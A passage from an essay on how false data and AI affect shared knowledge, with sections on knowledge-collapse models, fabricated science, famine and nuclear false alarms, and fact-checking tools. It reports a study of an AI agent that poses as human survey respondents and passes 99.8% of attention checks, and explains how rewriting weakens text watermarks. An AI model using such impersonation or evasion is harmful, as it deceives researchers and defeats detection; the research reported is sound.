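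| Learning per period | After 1 period | After 5 periods | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| *L* = 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| *L* = 1 | 3.8 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| *L* = 0 | 3.3 | 1.4 | 0 |

In the full model, *L* also depends on *X*. Doctors who understand less about disease gain less from studying a patient, so they study even less, and general knowledge falls further. Whether it falls all the way to zero depends on the elasticity of effort, which is the percentage by which effort falls when the reward for it falls by 1%. The critical value is 4. If the reward halves, effort falls to half its original level when the elasticity is 1 and to one thirty-second when it is 5.

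When the elasticity is above 4 and the AI's accuracy is below a certain threshold, a community that starts with enough general knowledge keeps it, but one that starts with too little eventually loses it all. Above that threshold, every community eventually loses all its general knowledge, however much it had at the start. Shared knowledge can therefore drop suddenly when AI becomes slightly more accurate.

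The AI's advice in this model contains random errors but no lies or bias, and making it more accurate causes the collapse. The economists even consider a regulator who deliberately makes the advice less accurate. Their argument, if correct, is a reason to worry about AI, but not about AI-generated false data, and better fact-checking of the AI's advice could make matters worse.

### How likely is knowledge collapse?

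An elasticity above 4 would be very high. Economists usually estimate that people change their working hours by less than 1% when their pay changes by 1%. Effort at learning may respond more strongly, but *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) points out that the original paper does not estimate how strongly. The threshold of 4 depends on the assumption that half the effort yields half the contribution to general knowledge. If it yielded only a quarter, the threshold would fall to 2.

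Increasingly accurate AI advice can still do harm when the elasticity is low. General knowledge then survives at any given level of accuracy, but it shrinks as accuracy rises. Under mild assumptions, people's welfare first rises with the AI's accuracy, then declines towards zero as accuracy increases without limit.

The main version of the model also assumes that only people produce general knowledge. In another version, Acemoglu and colleagues let AI add some through synthetic data, which here means new results that AI discovers itself. General knowledge then can't fall to zero. In the table above, if people stopped learning and AI alone contributed 1 per period, *X* would settle at 2.7. More accurate AI advice would still reduce the total by discouraging people from learning. AI already contributes new results in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof, but this is harder in medicine,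 where testing a treatment can take years.

In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that everyone in the model is identical and that each generation leaves before the next arrives. Real communities have older specialists who teach, edit and correct others as their main activity. Robbins compares them to the grandmothers who, according to some anthropologists, helped humans evolve long lives by providing for the young. Good advice from AI doesn't take away their reason for passing on what they know. Even a few of them would keep *L* from ever reaching zero, as the synthetic data does. This is a strong argument against total collapse, but it doesn't rule out a large decline. Many of these specialists also depend on salaries, and a medical school with fewer students would employ fewer teachers.

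The model probably also overstates how quickly general knowledge goes out of date. It assumes that all general knowledge becomes outdated at a steady rate, which fits financial markets better than anatomy. A medical profession that stopped learning would fall behind on new diseases long before it forgot basic anatomy. But knowledge of new diseases may be what matters for survival.

### Stack Overflow and Wikipedia

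Some public knowledge-sharing has declined in the way the model predicts. Programmers post questions on Stack Overflow, a website where anyone can read the answers. Kallel and El Louadi cite a 2024 study by Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs, who found that the number of questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release. That fall is relative to similar sites where people had less access to ChatGPT or less use for it. In December 2025, people posted fewer than 4,000 questions, 78% fewer than a year earlier, according to the trade publication DevClass.

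Wikipedia has held up better, but Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that people read and wrote less on the site in subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute for an article. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that human page views had fallen by about 8% from the same months of 2024. It blamed search engines that answer questions directly, often with AI, and young people's preference for social video. Fewer readers could eventually mean fewer volunteers to write and correct articles.

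Neither decline shows that people know less. The number of questions on Stack Overflow was falling before ChatGPT, and many of the questions people stopped asking may already have been answered there. Kallel and El Louadi also suggest that the same reasoning may have moved to private chats and company documents, where it still exists but outsiders can't read or correct it. Shared knowledge could also grow if people use the time AI saves them to work on harder problems and publish what they find.

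### One AI for everyone

People also learn from each other's opinions, and AI can change whose opinions count. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models a population in which everyone starts with an honest but imperfect estimate of some fact and repeatedly averages it with the opinions of others. An AI system learns from these opinions and feeds a summary back to everyone.

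In a population where two thirds belong to a majority group and the rest to a minority, the majority's estimates would ideally get two thirds of the influence on what everyone ends up believing. If the groups rarely talk to each other, the majority can get up to four fifths of the influence, even without AI. An AI system that gives the majority more than four fifths of the weight in training makes the final belief less accurate than it would be without AI. Retraining the system quickly on opinions it has already influenced worsens the problem. Past a certain retraining speed, if the groups are separate enough, no mix of training data reliably improves on having no AI.

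Local sources inform people better than a single AI system that covers every subject. Suppose fishermen know about fish stocks and hospital staff know about an outbreak. A fishing newspaper that learns from the fishermen and a medical AI system that learns from the hospital staff improve everyone's knowledge of both subjects. If one AI system replaces them and uses the same mix of opinions for everything, people end up knowing less about at least one subject than they did with the local sources. They may still know more than they would with no local sources and no AI system.

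This result depends heavily on the assumption that the single system uses the same mix of sources for every subject. A real chatbot can rely on doctors for medicine and fishermen for fish, so one company's AI could work like many local sources. The model is more convincing as a warning about a popular system that keeps learning from people who have already consulted it, because their agreement looks like independent confirmation even though their errors are correlated.

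### False data in science

A different kind of erosion requires false data, because it happens when fabricated material enters the records that experts and AI systems consult. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, give a hypothetical example of how such material might spread. An AI agent writing a market report finds a fictional story about a company's collapse on social media and reports it as news. Other AI systems repeat the report, and the story soon seems to have several sources. Marchal, Chan and colleagues also expect AI to make fact-checking much faster.

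Fabricated references have already reached respected publications. In January 2026 GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI text, said it had checked all 4,841 papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. It confirmed 100 made-up references, all missed by reviewers, in 51 of the papers (about 1%). The organisers replied, correctly, that a wrong reference does not necessarily invalidate a paper's findings, but it does suggest that neither the authors nor the reviewers looked it up.

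Software could check every reference before publication, but invented measurements are harder to catch. In 2023 three Italian eye researchers reported in *JAMA Ophthalmology* that they had asked GPT-4 to make up data for a clinical trial. The fake results, covering hundreds of eyes, made one operation look better than another, contrary to the real evidence. Two specialists who examined the data for *Nature* found signs of fabrication, such as too many ages ending in 7 or 8. A newer model, or a more careful forger, would probably avoid that mistake.

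Real data can also lead to false findings if people analyse them carelessly and in bulk. In a 2025 paper in *PLOS Biology*, Tulsi Suchak and colleagues counted papers that used a large American health survey to link a single factor to a disease. Researchers published about four a year from 2014 to 2021, and 190 in roughly the first nine months of 2024. Of 28 such papers on depression, only 13 had findings that held up after a standard correction for the number of links tested. Suchak and colleagues suspect that AI contributed to the increase, but they couldn't show how many of the papers used it.

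These examples don't show what share of science is false or whether that share is rising. The danger is greatest in small fields, where a few fabricated trials could make up much of the evidence that a doctor or chatbot relies on.

### AI agents that answer surveys

Researchers in many fields pay people to answer questions online and assume that a sensible set of answers comes from a person. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, tested that assumption in a study published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November 2025. He built an AI agent that takes on a character with a given age, education and politics, remembers its earlier answers and writes in a suitable style. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, which are trick questions meant to catch careless people and bots.

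Each set of answers cost about five cents, while a person might earn $1.50 for the same survey. Anyone who can open many accounts therefore has a reason to cheat, even if they don't care about the result. Westwood also calculated that between 10 and 52 fake responses would have been enough to change which candidate was ahead in seven national polls before the 2024 US election. This is less alarming than it sounds, because a one-point lead in a poll of 1,500 people is only 15 people, and a careful reader would already have considered the race too close to call.

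His experiment shows that the fraud is possible but doesn't show how common it is. Many official surveys are harder to infiltrate because statisticians choose households from a list of addresses instead of accepting anyone who signs up.

Fake answers do the most damage to estimates of rare behaviour. If 2% of the answers in a survey of American adults came from bots that say yes or no at random, 1% of adults, or more than two million people, would appear to do something that nobody does. Human respondents have already misled a health agency in this way. In 2020 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported from an online survey that 4% of adults had drunk or gargled diluted bleach, soapy water or disinfectant to protect themselves from COVID-19. When other researchers repeated the survey with better checks, they found that at least 80% of such reports came from careless or dishonest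 respondents, and most of the rest came from people who had ticked the wrong box.

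## When false data has killed, or nearly killed, on a large scale

The false bleach figures did little damage because other researchers were free to repeat the survey. In China, false harvest figures that nobody was free to check contributed to the famine of 1959 to 1961, one of the deadliest in history.

### China's imaginary harvests

In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise China within a few years. The government merged farms into huge communes and moved millions of farm workers into steelmaking and other industries. Local officials competed to please Mao by announcing record harvests, called "sputniks" after the Soviet satellite. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) reports that on 8 June 1958 officials of a commune in Henan province claimed a wheat yield equal to about 15 tonnes a hectare. A good European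 wheat field today yields about 8. By late September 1958 the highest wheat claim had reached 64 tonnes a hectare, and officials in Guangdong had claimed about 450 tonnes for rice.

Fan and colleagues list 22 provinces that overstated their total harvest for 1958. Jilin overstated its harvest the least, by 13%, while Shandong overstated its harvest by 308%.

The central government used these reports to decide how much grain to take. Suppose a county harvests 100 tonnes and the state takes a quarter, leaving the villagers 75. If the county's officials report 200 tonnes, the state's quarter is 50 tonnes and the villagers keep only 50, a third less than if the report had been accurate.

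Something similar happened across the country. In 1959 grain output fell by 15%, but the state took more grain than the year before (10% more in one passage of the paper and 14.5% more in another). Mao and his colleagues were so sure of a surplus that they cut the area sown with grain from 128 million hectares to 116 million. They also exported 4.16 million tonnes more grain than they imported, enough to feed about 20 million people for a year at a bare ration of 200 kilograms each.

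Estimates of the deaths vary widely because the records are poor. Fan and colleagues cite 16 million to 30 million, while *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) gives 16.5 million to 45 million. Fan and colleagues themselves count about 4 million famine deaths in 1959 and 10 million in 1960.

China's leaders knew that the reports were inflated. In November 1958 Tan Zhenlin, the vice-premier in charge of agriculture, allowed for exaggeration and told Mao that the harvest was 425 million tonnes, or 375 million at worst. It was about 200 million. The productivity argument's ceiling on losses did not hold here, because Tan discounted the reports so little that even his worst case was nearly double the real harvest.

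Beijing also had no independent way to correct him. The state had closed the private grain markets, so a shortage could not show up as rising prices. The newspapers were full of inflated harvest claims, and local officials staged what visiting leaders saw. The national statistics bureau had no local offices of its own. Its director, Xue Muqiao, advised provincial statisticians to report whatever pleased their provincial leaders but to keep the real figures in case Beijing asked for them.

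People who spoke up suffered for it. Mao purged his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, in 1959 for criticising the Great Leap and its false reports. A few local officials did report shortages that year, but Beijing told them to find their own solutions. Months later they replied that the problem was under control, although it had got worse.

In Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan, at least a million people died between October 1959 and April 1960, and local leaders stopped refugees from leaving. Mao heard about it only in late October 1960. He then sent his bodyguards to their home villages to report what they saw, apparently because he no longer trusted the usual channels. Early in 1961 Liu Shaoqi, the second most powerful man in the Party, spent two months in his home province of Hunan and found out how false the figures were. That year the government took less grain, imported 5.8 million tonnes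 and began sending workers back to the farms.

### Lies, policy and coercion

False reports were only part of the cause of the famine, and scholars disagree about how large a part. Fan and colleagues compared two decisions to find out who knew about it. Beijing decided how much grain left each province, and provincial officials decided how much of the grain they had collected to sell back to hungry villages. In data for 1954 to 1966, provincial officials sold back more grain where the famine was worse, starting in 1959 or earlier. Beijing did not take less grain from the worst-hit provinces until 1961. Fan and colleagues conclude that provincial officials knew about the famine while leaders in Beijing did not.

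However, the test measures what people did, so it cannot distinguish a leader who did not know about the deaths from one who knew and accepted them. Fan and colleagues reply that peasants were Mao's political base and that he reversed his policies once he understood the scale of the famine. In *Mao's Great Famine* (2010), the historian Frank Dikötter argues that leaders had plenty of evidence of starvation and pressed on regardless. He estimates that at least 45 million people died, of whom at least 2.5 million were beaten or tortured to death. False figures could help explain the size of the grain quotas, but they do not explain the beatings and torture.

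Meng and colleagues blame the way the state collected grain. They calculate that villages kept enough food on average to prevent a severe famine if everyone had received an equal share. But more people died in regions that produced more food per head. They argue that this happened because the state took a larger share from productive regions, based on the harvest it expected, and could not adjust when the real harvest was smaller. If so, honest reports at harvest time would have come too late to help.

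Fan and colleagues object that the system had adjusted before. After the floods of 1954, the state cut its demands on Hubei province from 1.95 million tonnes to 1.5 million and sent in another 0.45 million. Provinces with falling harvests generally got some relief in every year from 1954 to 1962 except 1959 and 1960, when the reports were most misleading. This is a good argument that the rigidity came partly from bad information. The two explanations also overlap, because a quota based on an expected harvest will be wrong if the expectation is wrong.

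The false expectations came before the false reports. An, Li and Yang (2001), in *China's Great Leap*, attribute the disaster to a systemic failure of central planning, encouraged by unrealistic hopes for agriculture. Mao wanted miraculous harvests and punished officials who doubted they were possible, so the other officials made them up. Their reports then encouraged him to go further. The effects of the false reports are therefore hard to separate from those of the coercion that produced them, and scholars have not agreed on what share of the deaths the reports caused.

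After relief began, deaths fell from about 10 million in 1960 to about 2 million in 1961, even though villages kept less food per head in 1961 than in either of the previous two years. This roughly suggests that if Beijing had learned the truth a year earlier and responded in the same way, it might have saved several million people. That estimate is probably high, because many of the weakest people had already died by 1961, and Mao might not have responded in the same way.

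### November 1979

Nuclear forces also depend on a few people acting on reports they can't check in person, and those people have minutes rather than years to act. NORAD is the joint American and Canadian command that watches for missiles and bombers. Shortly before 9 a.m. on 9 November 1979, its computers and those at the Pentagon and the Pentagon's back-up command post showed a massive Soviet nuclear attack, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*.

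NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow fed into the live display. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls the usual story, that somebody loaded a training tape by mistake, a distortion. After four months of investigation, NORAD's commander, James Hartinger, wrote to the head of the US Air Force that his staff had been unable to reproduce the failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it (Hartinger, 1980).

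The simulated data ran for three minutes, and NORAD took eight minutes to decide with confidence that no attack was under way, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*. But according to a declassified memo that appears to describe this alarm, published by the National Security Archive, officers at the Pentagon and the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, noticed anomalies in less than 60 seconds. Staff at NORAD noticed inconsistencies after about a minute.

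They could do this because the warning system had two kinds of sensor. Hart and Goldwater (1980) explained to the Senate in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that satellites detect the heat of a missile's engine and ground radars track the missile itself. The sensors that watch for submarine-launched missiles also sent their data to the other command posts without going through NORAD. The simulated attack had entered the system at NORAD's computers, so officers elsewhere could compare NORAD's picture with the sensor data, which showed no missiles.

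Before NORAD cancelled the alarm, ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post for nuclear war, without the president aboard. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* suggests that officers were sceptical from the start because tension between the superpowers was low. The timing was partly luck, since relations had been getting worse for a year and the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan the next month.

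Another false alarm followed on 3 June 1980, when a faulty 46-cent chip replaced some of the zeros in NORAD's routine messages with twos. A display showed two incoming missiles, and then more, so bomber crews started their engines. The officers grew suspicious because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and displays at different command posts showed different attacks.

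One of these alarms nearly reached President Jimmy Carter. His national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, woke at 3 a.m. to a call about 250 missiles, then heard in a second call that there were 2,200. According to the memoirs of Robert Gates, a former aide, Brzezinski was convinced that the US had to strike back. A minute before he planned to ring Carter, he learned in a third call that the other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dates this to November 1979, as Gates's account implies, but Kimball (2019) places it in June 1980. The later date fits better, because the June alarm began at 2:26 a.m. and 2,200 is the kind of number the faulty chip would produce.

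These cases were rare among many warnings. Hart and Goldwater reported that in the eighteen months to June 1980, American officers held 147 low-level conferences about detections that might have threatened North America. The officers held only four at the next level, which brings in senior commanders, and none at the top level, which brings in the president. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the US had not come close to nuclear war in June 1980. But they noted an "air of confusion" once officers knew the data were wrong, and wondered whether the same people could have recognised a real attack that began with stray data.

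The American response to a false alarm can also look like a threat to the other side. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the 1979 error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". When journalists asked whether Soviet officers might see an American alert and raise their own, a US defence official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as America's.

GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the US Congress's auditors, says the Air Force spent $16 million on a separate test centre after the 1979 alarm so that nobody would have to test software on the live warning system again. After the 1980 alarms, NORAD changed its routine messages, and the Strategic Air Command told its duty officers to check NORAD's warnings against the sensors before alerting bomber crews.

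### September 1983

The best-known Soviet false alarm began with the sensors. On the night of 26 September 1983, a computer that processed satellite data reported the launch of an American missile and, within minutes, several more, for a total of five according to Physics Today. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had his crew test the equipment and software, and they found no fault. But the satellite pictures, which the crew could also see, did not confirm a launch. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false.

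Petrov had other reasons to doubt the alarm, according to *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025). He thought an attack out of the blue was unlikely, and that a real one would involve far more than a handful of missiles. He also knew that the satellite system was new and unreliable. Ground radars, which would have picked up real missiles some minutes later, showed nothing. A commission later found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

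Podvig (2022), who runs the Russian Nuclear Forces Project, praises Petrov's judgment but questions the common claim that he saved the world. Podvig doubts that a war would have followed if Petrov had judged the alarm to be real. The computer had apparently already sent the alarm up the chain, where it had to pass through three more command centres before anyone decided how to respond, and Podvig thinks somebody there would have recognised the error. On a warning alone, Soviet leaders would probably have done no more than issue a "preliminary command", which made it physically possible to send a launch order. They then planned to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before launching anything.

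Podvig's case is persuasive, though he admits that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the attack. Other incidents support it. In January 1978 the commander of a Soviet radar site, while showing his equipment to a visiting Party official, ran the computer in training mode without telling his superiors. The exercise data showed a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached the General Staff. Officers at the early-warning army's headquarters cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the imaginary missiles were due to land. In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent about thirty missile command centres an order to go on alert, and only one obeyed.

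The most important safeguard was therefore a policy that did not require anyone to trust the warning, and it may now be weaker. Since 2020 Russia's published doctrine has allowed nuclear use in response to "reliable data" that ballistic missiles are on their way, and in 2024 the government extended this to mass launches of aircraft and other weapons. Podvig suspects that the actual procedure has changed little. The US has had the option of launching while under attack since the late 1970s, and the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair argued that this weakened the requirement to confirm an attack first.

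### AI fakes in recent wars

The false data in China and in these alarms was not AI-generated. The best evidence about AI fakes in a crisis between nuclear powers comes from May 2025, when India and Pakistan fought for four days. India struck targets in Pakistan on 7 May, two weeks after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir.

During the fighting, the Pakistani army's spokesman, Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, appeared to admit the loss of two fighter jets in a video doctored with AI. The video drew hundreds of thousands of views on X, and some Indian news outlets repeated the claim. Other false claims spread without AI. The Pakistani government's X account posted a video game clip as real combat footage, and Indian television channels reported an attack on Karachi's port that never happened.

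At least one senior official believed an AI-generated fake. On 15 May, Pakistan's deputy prime minister, Ishaq Dar, praised the air force in the Senate by quoting a fake front page of Britain's *Daily Telegraph*. The Pakistani newspaper *Dawn* exposed the mistake. By then the ceasefire was five days old, and the mistake caused only embarrassment.

The volume of fakes has since grown. During the twelve-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking team, found that the three most popular fake videos had over 100 million views between them. After the US and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, the *New York Times* identified more than 110 different AI-generated images and videos in about two weeks. Some showed explosions in Tel Aviv and burning American warships. In March, X said it would suspend payments to users for 90 days if they posted unlabelled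 AI-made videos of war.

No commander in any of these wars is publicly known to have ordered or cancelled an attack because of an AI fake. Militaries have their own radars, drones, pilots and radio links, so they can check a report that a warship is on fire by contacting its captain. But such a case may have happened without becoming public, because governments keep these episodes secret. One American false alarm from May 1980 became public only when the National Security Archive published the documents in 2012.

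Officials have also reacted to simpler fakes. In December 2016 a website published an invented story in which an Israeli minister threatened Pakistan with nuclear attack. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, believed it and reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. The Israeli defence ministry replied that the story was fiction. No forces moved, but Asif, who was near the top of Pakistan's nuclear chain of command, had made a threat without checking the story.

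Researchers who study nuclear crises worry about this kind of mistake. *Three Tweets to Midnight*, a 2020 book edited by Harold Trinkunas, Herbert Lin and Benjamin Loehrke, considers how social media could mislead leaders or inflame the public until compromise becomes difficult. Erin Dumbacher argues in *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (*Foreign Affairs*, December 2025) that a convincing fake could persuade a leader that an attack is coming. Seger adds that a false nuclear scare could distract governments from a different threat. All three describe possible dangers without estimating how likely they are.

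The danger seems greatest before any launch, when a fake video could make a leader expect an attack, even though it can't make a radar detect a missile. Petrov dismissed the alarm partly because he thought a surprise attack was implausible. If he had spent the evening watching a convincing fake video of an American president promising one, he might have judged the same warning of five missiles differently.

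### Position and checks mattered more than volume

| | Amount of false data | Where it entered | Independent check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese famine | Harvest reports from local officials | Official reports used to set grain quotas | None that worked for about two years | 16 million to 45 million deaths, from several causes |
| November 1979 | Three minutes of simulated attack | NORAD's warning computers | Satellites and radars | Alarm over in eight minutes |
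| September 1983 | Five reported missiles | Computer processing satellite data | Satellite pictures, radars, higher command centres | Officers recognised the error |
| Wars of 2025 and 2026 | Fakes with over 100 million views | Mostly social media | Armies' own sources, fact-checkers | No known military decision |

The largest quantity of false data did the least known harm. The harm depended more on whether the data reached somebody with the power to act on it, and whether that person had another source to compare it with. In 1979 that other source was a satellite that did not depend on NORAD's computers. In China the statisticians, newspapers and officials who could have corrected the harvest reports all answered to people who wanted high figures.

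These four cases are not a random sample and can't prove a general rule. The engineers who built the warning systems expected errors, while Mao's government treated doubt as disloyalty. The volume of false data could matter more if it weakens the checks, for example if an AI system that briefs a commander picks up the same fake through several channels. Officers who see many false alarms may also become slow to believe a true one.

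The famine still shows that false data can do more than waste time and money. The Chinese government took about two years to notice the consequences, and by then about 15 million people had died.

### The famine, nuclear war and extinction

Even by the highest estimate of its death toll, the famine was far from an existential catastrophe in the strict sense. It killed between 2% and 7% of China's people, and by 1963 the population was larger than before the famine.

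Whether nuclear war would meet that standard is disputed. The main route to extinction is through the climate, because smoke from burning cities could block sunlight for years and ruin harvests around the world. In *Nature Food* in 2022, Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that more than 5 billion people could die after a full-scale war between the US and Russia, and more than 2 billion after one between India and Pakistan. Those who fear an existential catastrophe argue that survivors might never rebuild, or might die out in the chaos that followed.

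Those who doubt it point out that even the higher figure leaves billions of people alive, many of them far from any target, with much of humanity's knowledge intact. The climate estimates are uncertain too. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated a war between India and Pakistan and found that too little soot would rise high enough to cause a nuclear winter. In a 2002 paper, Bostrom treated an all-out war between the US and the Soviet Union as a possible existential catastrophe but excluded a smaller war between India and Pakistan. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at about one in a thousand over the next century, mostly because he thinks humanity would probably survive such a war and recover.

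## Can societies repair the damage?

The view that false data are only an economic harm depends most on whether societies can repair the damage. If people discover a falsehood and correct its effects, they lose some time and money, but the losses then stop. If the damage outlasts the false data, it can build up.

### Two hoaxes on the stock market

Some of the fastest repairs on record took place in financial markets. At 1:07 p.m. on 23 April 2013, hackers used the Twitter account of the Associated Press, a news agency, to falsely report that two explosions at the White House had injured President Barack Obama. The main US share indexes lost 1% within minutes, KQED reported. According to Business Insurance's *Hackers seize AP Twitter feed, send market moving bogus message*, the plunge lasted three minutes and temporarily erased $136.5 billion from the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.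 Foxman and Phillips, in *Markets briefly crash after AP's hacked Twitter account falsely reports White House*, put the index near its low at 1:10. The Associated Press (2013) published its denial at 1:12, and prices recovered almost as quickly as they had fallen. DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic* points out that the story never appeared on the agency's own news wire, so a trader with access to the wire could have become suspicious even sooner.

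Ten years later, a fake that was probably AI-generated had a smaller effect. On 22 May 2023, a picture of smoke rising near the Pentagon spread on Twitter, and the S&P 500 fell by about 0.3%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How a fake AI photo of a Pentagon blast went viral* (2023). The dip lasted ten minutes (Deccan Herald's *Fake image of Pentagon explosion briefly goes viral*), and local authorities debunked the report within 20 minutes (Kertscher, PolitiFact). The typed sentence in 2013 had moved the market about three times as far, presumably because it came from an account that traders trusted.

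Markets correct this kind of error quickly because the first traders to check a report can profit from it. If shares fall 1% on a false report, a trader who buys $10 million of them at the bottom makes about $100,000 when they recover. That profit makes it well worth calling Washington to check the report, and the purchase helps to push the price back up. Most of the $136.5 billion was also never lost to the economy, because people who sold at the bottom lost money to people who bought.

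Politics offers no such reward for checking claims. A voter who spends an evening checking a claim about immigration does all the work and gets almost none of the benefit, since her vote will hardly ever decide an election. She may even be better off believing the claim if it is false but her friends believe it. A party that gains from a falsehood can keep repeating it after it is corrected, and if an election takes place in the meantime, the result usually stands.

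Markets are also slow to correct false information when the truth takes years to come out. Before the 2008 financial crisis, rating agencies gave their top grade to bundles of risky mortgages. Many investors relied on those grades until large numbers of homeowners stopped paying.

### Labels, watermarks and detectors

Files can be checked faster if they carry a provenance record, a digitally signed statement of which camera or program made the file and how people have edited it since. At an event described in the Content Authenticity Initiative's *AI and the Future of Knowledge*, epistemic security researcher Elizabeth Seger and Andy Dudfield of Full Fact recommended such records as a way to rebuild trust in authoritative sources. The event's host promotes the technology, and the speakers gave opinions rather than test results.

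A provenance record is useful only if platforms show it. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI-made video with such a record to eight social media platforms. Only YouTube told users anything about the video's origin, and it put the notice in a description that they had to open.

A watermark is a hidden pattern that an AI system puts into its content. In one method for text, a secret key divides the vocabulary in half at each step, and the model favours words in one half. Ordinary writing would use favoured words about 50% of the time. If watermarked writing uses them 70% of the time, a 200-word passage would contain 140 instead of about 100. Ordinary writing would reach that count by chance less than once in ten million passages. Google DeepMind compared replies with and without a related watermark in about 20 million chats with its Gemini chatbot, and reported in *Nature*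 in 2024 that users rated them equally highly.

Rewriting weakens the pattern. If someone replaces half the words, the expected count falls to 120, which about one human passage in 350 would reach by chance. A school or newspaper that used 120 as its threshold would wrongly flag nearly 3,000 of every million human passages. Watermarks are also more likely to catch careless users than determined forgers, who can use a model that doesn't add one.

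Detectors look for signs of AI in content that has no label. They tend to do badly on fakes unlike those they were trained on. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* tested freely available detectors on fakes that had circulated in 2024, and a standard measure of accuracy was 45% to 50% lower than on older test sets. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts. People without training have little confidence in their own judgment. In a YouGov poll of British adults for Full Fact's *A system under strain* (2026), only 3% said it was very easy to tell a genuine video from an AI-generated one.

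### Community Notes

Other repairs deal with the claim instead of the file. Users of X, formerly Twitter, can propose a short correction to a post through its Community Notes program. X shows the note to everyone only if enough people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful.

In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) tracked 40,078 posts from spring 2023, of which 6,757 received a note. They compared each noted post with a weighted mix of similar posts without notes. Once a note appeared, a post gained 46.1% fewer reposts than expected, but over its whole life the reduction was only 11.6%. This implies that about three quarters of the reposts had happened before the note arrived (11.6 ÷ 46.1 is roughly one quarter). Notes lowered total views by 5.5%.

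*From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) cites an analysis of 2.2 million posts in which notes took an average of 24 hours to appear, although 99.3% of the misleading posts had received a debunking reply within two hours. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) mentions an earlier analysis that found no significant fall in engagement after X introduced notes across the platform, probably because the notes appeared too late.

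AI has increased the number of Community Notes. In September 2025 X began to let AI programs propose notes, while people still decide which ones appear. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of helpful notes per day has risen by 86% since then. In June 2026 a single AI writer produced 52% of the notes that X showed. AI wrote all the helpful notes on 42% of the posts that had any, so many of those posts might otherwise have gone uncorrected. Miller and colleagues work for the company that runs the scheme, and they measured whether people found notes helpful, which is not quite the same as whether the notes were true.

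AI-written notes also did better than human ones in an outside test. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, had their own program write 1,614 notes over three months and compared them with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings. Raters in the political centre scored the AI notes about 10 percentage points higher, and raters on the left and right preferred them too. The program did best on subjects such as health, which have well-established sources to cite, but had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content.

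Lasting damage need not grow if repair speeds up as much as the flow of false data, and the rise in notes shows that AI can help with repair. But notes do not seem to reform the people who post falsehoods. Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026), in *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, followed 19,854 accounts for four weeks before and after corrections and found no overall change in how many misleading posts they wrote. The quarter of accounts that had been most misleading beforehand went on to post 10.2% more.

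### Asking an AI whether something is true

Many people now ask a chatbot instead of reading the notes. *@Grok Is This True?* counts 1.67 million English-language fact-check requests that X users made to Grok and Perplexity on the platform between February and September 2025.

In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) collected 47,899 requests to Grok from early 2026 about posts on X. Where Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4% of the posts to be true, so users were doubting true posts about as often as false ones. Community Notes can't help with the true posts, because X never displays a note that confirms a post, although contributors wrote 2,981 such notes about the posts in the study. Professional fact-checkers rarely publish confirmations either, and only 11% of PolitiFact's verdicts are "true" or "mostly true".

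Grok's verdicts can be wrong. Wack and Warren cite a comparison on 188 posts in which an earlier version of Grok agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9% of the time. But the fact-checkers agreed with each other only 59.3% of the time, so many of the posts were probably hard for anyone to judge.

An accurate AI fact-checker may also fail to help its readers. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), ChatGPT correctly identified 90% of false headlines, but people who saw its verdicts became no better at telling true headlines from false. The experiment had 2,159 participants, according to PsyPost's *ChatGPT fact checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines, study finds*. Those who saw the verdicts believed true headlines less when ChatGPT wrongly called them false, and believed false headlines more when it was unsure. Human fact-checks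 did improve people's judgment. Today's models are much better and should give fewer wrong verdicts, but people may still misread uncertain ones.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

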